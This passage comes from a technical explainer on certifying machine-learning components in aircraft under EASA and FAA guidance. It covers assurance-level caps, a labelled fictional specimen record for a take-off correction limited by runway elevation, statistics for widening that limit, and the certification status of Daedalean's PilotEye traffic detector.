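The FAA has no counterpart to EASA's numbered objectives. It plans to rely on industry standards, so the delay to ARP6983 affects its applicants too. Research for US regulators has also moved slowly. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) covers work from September 2021 to September 2024 but was not published until June 2026. It describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

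An applicant in the United States can still expect questions about limits. The tasks for engineers listed in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* include establishing a model's limits and finding the situations in which confidence in it falls. A record written for EASA's objectives would probably be useful in discussions with the FAA, although the agency wouldn't have to accept the argument.

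### The cap on assurance levels

Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level from A to E according to the worst effect of its failure. Level A is for failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level E is for failures with no effect on safety. In Issue 02, EASA limits the levels at which it will initially accept learned components:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
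|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| B | Hazardous | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| C | Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | Accepted | Not accepted |
| D | Minor | Accepted | Accepted |

EASA gives two reasons for the cap on supervised learning: there is little experience with the guidance in operation, and nobody has yet established how an applicant could meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The cap is stricter for unsupervised learning, which uses examples without correct answers, because methods such as generalisation bounds are less mature for it.

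The cap still appears to apply. Issue 02 is the latest final version, and EASA said it would revisit the cap after gaining experience. Its announcements of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 don't mention lifting the cap, but an announcement could easily omit such a detail, so an applicant would be wise to check with EASA before choosing a design.

Restricting the model to runways above sea level doesn't lower the assurance level it needs. The restriction reduces the number of take-offs in which the model can fail, but the assurance level depends on how bad a failure could be. A model with full control of the elevator could cause a crash at any runway, so it would need level A, which is above the cap, and EASA would not accept it. Restricting the model to cruise might help, because the crew would have time to recover and the worst effect of a failure might be less severe.

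Another option is to limit what the model can do. In conventional practice, an independent safeguard can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for the component it protects against. EASA doesn't allow such reductions for parts inside a machine-learning constituent. It is unclear from that wording whether a conventional limiter outside the constituent could justify assigning level C to the whole constituent, so this option would also need EASA's agreement.

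### A specimen record for runways below sea level

The record below is an illustration. No applicant has filed it, and the design and its test results are fictional.

The design uses the limited correction described earlier. The conventional nose-up command is off by at most 0.5 degrees, and ordinary code outside the constituent keeps the learned correction within 1 degree. The aircraft can tolerate a total error of 1 degree. The constituent's domain starts at sea level, and the conventional function covers every runway from −1,300 ft up.

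The questions in the last column paraphrase those that EASA suggested in its September paper for early discussions between authorities and applicants.

| Entry | Specimen text | Reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Limit and parameter | The learned correction may act only on take-offs from runways at 0 ft or higher. The parameter is published runway elevation above mean sea level, not pressure altitude. | What are the boundaries of the intended domain? |
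| Evidence of the gap | Of 100,000 recorded take-offs, 10 are from below 0 ft, all from one runway at −210 ft in one week. Of the 13 bands of 100 ft between −1,300 and 0 ft, 12 have no data. | How did the applicant select the data, and are they representative? |
| Hazard if the model acted there | The correction could be wrong by 1 degree, giving a total error of 1.5 degrees. Effect: a longer take-off run or less clearance under the tail. Severity: major. | What risk does the system introduce? |
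| How inputs are blocked | Before take-off, conventional code looks up the runway's elevation and compares it with satellite altitude. The correction stays off if the elevation is below 0 ft or missing, or if the two values differ by more than 150 ft. The choice holds until the climb is complete. | Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge cases? |
| Fallback and its tests | The conventional command without the correction. Simulator tests every 100 ft from −1,300 to 15,000 ft, including gusts and an engine failure. Test flights from runways at −210 ft and −1,240 ft. Largest error: 0.5 degrees. | How does the evidence connect to the safety assessment? |
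| Wording for the crew | "Take-off correction is not available below sea level. Confirm CORR OFF and use CORR OFF take-off data." | What should the system not be used for? Is the crew's role realistic? |
| Condition for lifting the limit | Lower the limit to −210 ft after 299 consecutive take-offs in which the total error would have stayed within 1 degree. At least 90 must come from each of three runways between 0 and −210 ft, in summer and winter. Repeat the affected verification and obtain approval. | How does the applicant manage changes after the system enters service? |

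The comparison with satellite altitude is meant to catch wrong elevations in the database. If someone drops the minus sign for Furnace Creek, −210 ft becomes 210 ft, the two values differ by 420 ft, and the correction stays off. The same mistake at Schiphol, which is at −11 ft, produces a difference of only 22 ft, so the correction comes on. The check misses a dropped sign at runways less than 75 ft below sea level. With the rates of change assumed in the earlier smoothness calculation, the error at −75 ft would be at most about 0.3 degrees, which the aircraft can tolerate. A reviewer would want to see that reasoning in the record, because the check alone doesn't cover those runways.

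The severity in the hazard entry is valid only if the limiter works. If the limiter fails and the model produces a large wrong correction, the result could be far worse than a major failure. The limiter and the conventional function therefore need a higher assurance level than the learned part. An applicant who recorded only the severity of the limited error would understate how much conventional engineering the design requires.

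Because the choice comes before take-off, pilots don't have to react to a warning around lift-off. They need performance figures for take-off without the correction, because the aircraft may then use more runway. If the flight manual contained only figures for the corrected command, the crew could follow the restriction and still load the aircraft too heavily for the runway.

A reviewer can still object that the record covers only elevation. Any other known gap, such as hot days or strong crosswinds, needs its own entry. Combinations of gaps also need entries, because the fallback may be adequate on a low runway and in a crosswind but untested in both together.

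### Widening the limit after new data

The condition for lifting the limit is more useful if the applicant and the authority agree on it before the new recordings arrive. Otherwise, the applicant could stop counting after a favourable run. Suppose that the model's true failure rate is 1 per cent. It then has a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 take-offs without a failure. If the applicant makes five separate attempts, perhaps after small changes that don't really improve the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is

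1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent

The record should state what happens after a failure. A sensible rule is to require the applicant to explain the failure and report every attempt, including unsuccessful ones.

Without the minimum of 90 take-offs per runway, an operator could collect almost all 299 at Schiphol within weeks, but these would provide little evidence about a runway at −210 ft. Suitable runways exist at elevations between the two. For example, Jacqueline Cochran Regional Airport in California is at about −115 ft.

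Even 299 successful take-offs support only the 1 per cent bound, but the usual target for a major failure on large aeroplanes is about one in 100,000 flight hours. Counting take-offs at such runways can't realistically establish a rate that low, so the case for widening must also rest on physics and on the limiter. At −210 ft, standard air is only about 0.6 per cent denser than at sea level, and the take-offs are mainly a check that the model behaves as expected for such a small difference.

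The new recordings can come from ordinary service, with the model computing a correction that isn't applied. These recordings don't show how the aircraft would respond to the correction, so the applicant also needs simulations and some test flights with the correction switched on.

What the applicant must verify again depends on whether it changes the model:

| | Same model, lower limit | Retrained model |
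|---|---|---|
| New recordings | Verify their quality and coverage, then use all of them for testing | Verify them, then divide them among training, validation and test sets |
| Performance above sea level | Existing evidence remains valid | Test again across the whole domain |
| Version on the aircraft's computer | Unchanged | Test again |
| Elevation check | Test on both sides of −210 ft | Test on both sides of −210 ft |
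| Fallback | Confirm that it still covers lower runways | Also check switching between it and the new model |
| Safety assessment and crew documents | Update | Update |

Keeping the same model lets the applicant use all 299 take-offs for testing. If the applicant retrains and uses 100 of them for training and validation, 199 remain for testing, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent. Retraining may also change every adjustable number in the network, so it can change the model's behaviour at airports far above sea level. The applicant therefore can't limit its tests to the region it has added.

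Retraining is still the right choice if the old model does poorly on the new take-offs. The applicant may train on the recordings that revealed the problem, but they are no longer an independent test, so it needs other recordings to show that the retrained model works.

The new limit of −210 ft would lie exactly at the edge of the data. That may be acceptable for runway elevation because surveyors measure it accurately. The model must still behave correctly at this limit, and the applicant has to repeat the tests of small input errors there. Mach 0.4 at −210 ft also becomes a corner of the constituent domain, so it needs testing even if ordinary take-offs never reach that speed at that elevation.

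The authority itself will probably want to approve a change that allows the correction at more runways. Under the US rules on changes to an approved design, a change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability and operation. This change affects how the aircraft operates, so the FAA will probably treat it as major. The FAA also expects safety assurance for each new version of a model, which is another reason to keep the old version when it works.

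While the fleet is being updated, some aircraft will have the 0 ft limit and others the −210 ft limit, and one crew may fly both. EASA recommends in its guidance strict version control so that only tested and approved models enter service. The limit has to be under the same control, because an aircraft could otherwise receive the new limit with a model for which nobody had justified it. The correction would then act without sufficient evidence, even if every component worked as designed.

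Recordings from service can also show that a limit is too loose. If errors grow at runways where the correction is already allowed, the applicant should tighten the limit without waiting for 299 examples. The applicant can do this quickly if the fallback already covers those runways.

### The traffic-detection system that EASA expected to certify

Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic-detection system early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Continuous safety assessment would follow once the system was in service. CAPA doesn't name the product, but the most likely candidate is PilotEye, from the Zurich company Daedalean. PilotEye uses cameras to find other aircraft, including gliders that don't transmit their position.

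AOPA, the US pilots' association, says PilotEye is going through FAA and EASA certification at the same time. AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean was seeking level C approval for both PilotEye and a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista. Level C is the highest level EASA's cap allows, and it suits a product that supplements existing traffic warnings, because if the cameras miss an aircraft, the pilot still has those warnings and can look outside.

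As of early October 2026, there was no public sign that either authority had approved the product. EASA's September paper lists the agency's recent AI work without mentioning an approved traffic detector. Destinus (2026), the defence company that bought Daedalean in January, refers to Daedalean's "certified" technologies in its announcement but doesn't identify an approval. Either authority could still have approved the product with little publicity.

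Delays would not be surprising. Daedalean had planned to launch PilotEye in 2023 and had already applied to the FAA by then. EASA's first approval may also have been for a different system. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun warning systems to come first, followed by traffic detection.

PilotEye has not been approved, so it has no certified limits. Daedalean describes the camera-based system as suitable for visual meteorological conditions (weather clear enough for pilots to fly by sight). The company attributes this limit to the cameras and doesn't mention missing training data, so PilotEye isn't a clear example of a model restricted to the conditions its training data cover. Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, told Scerri in an interview that the company had started work on infrared sensors to improve detection in low light.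 Those sensors would give the model a new kind of input, so Daedalean would need new recordings and fresh verification before it could extend the product's limits.
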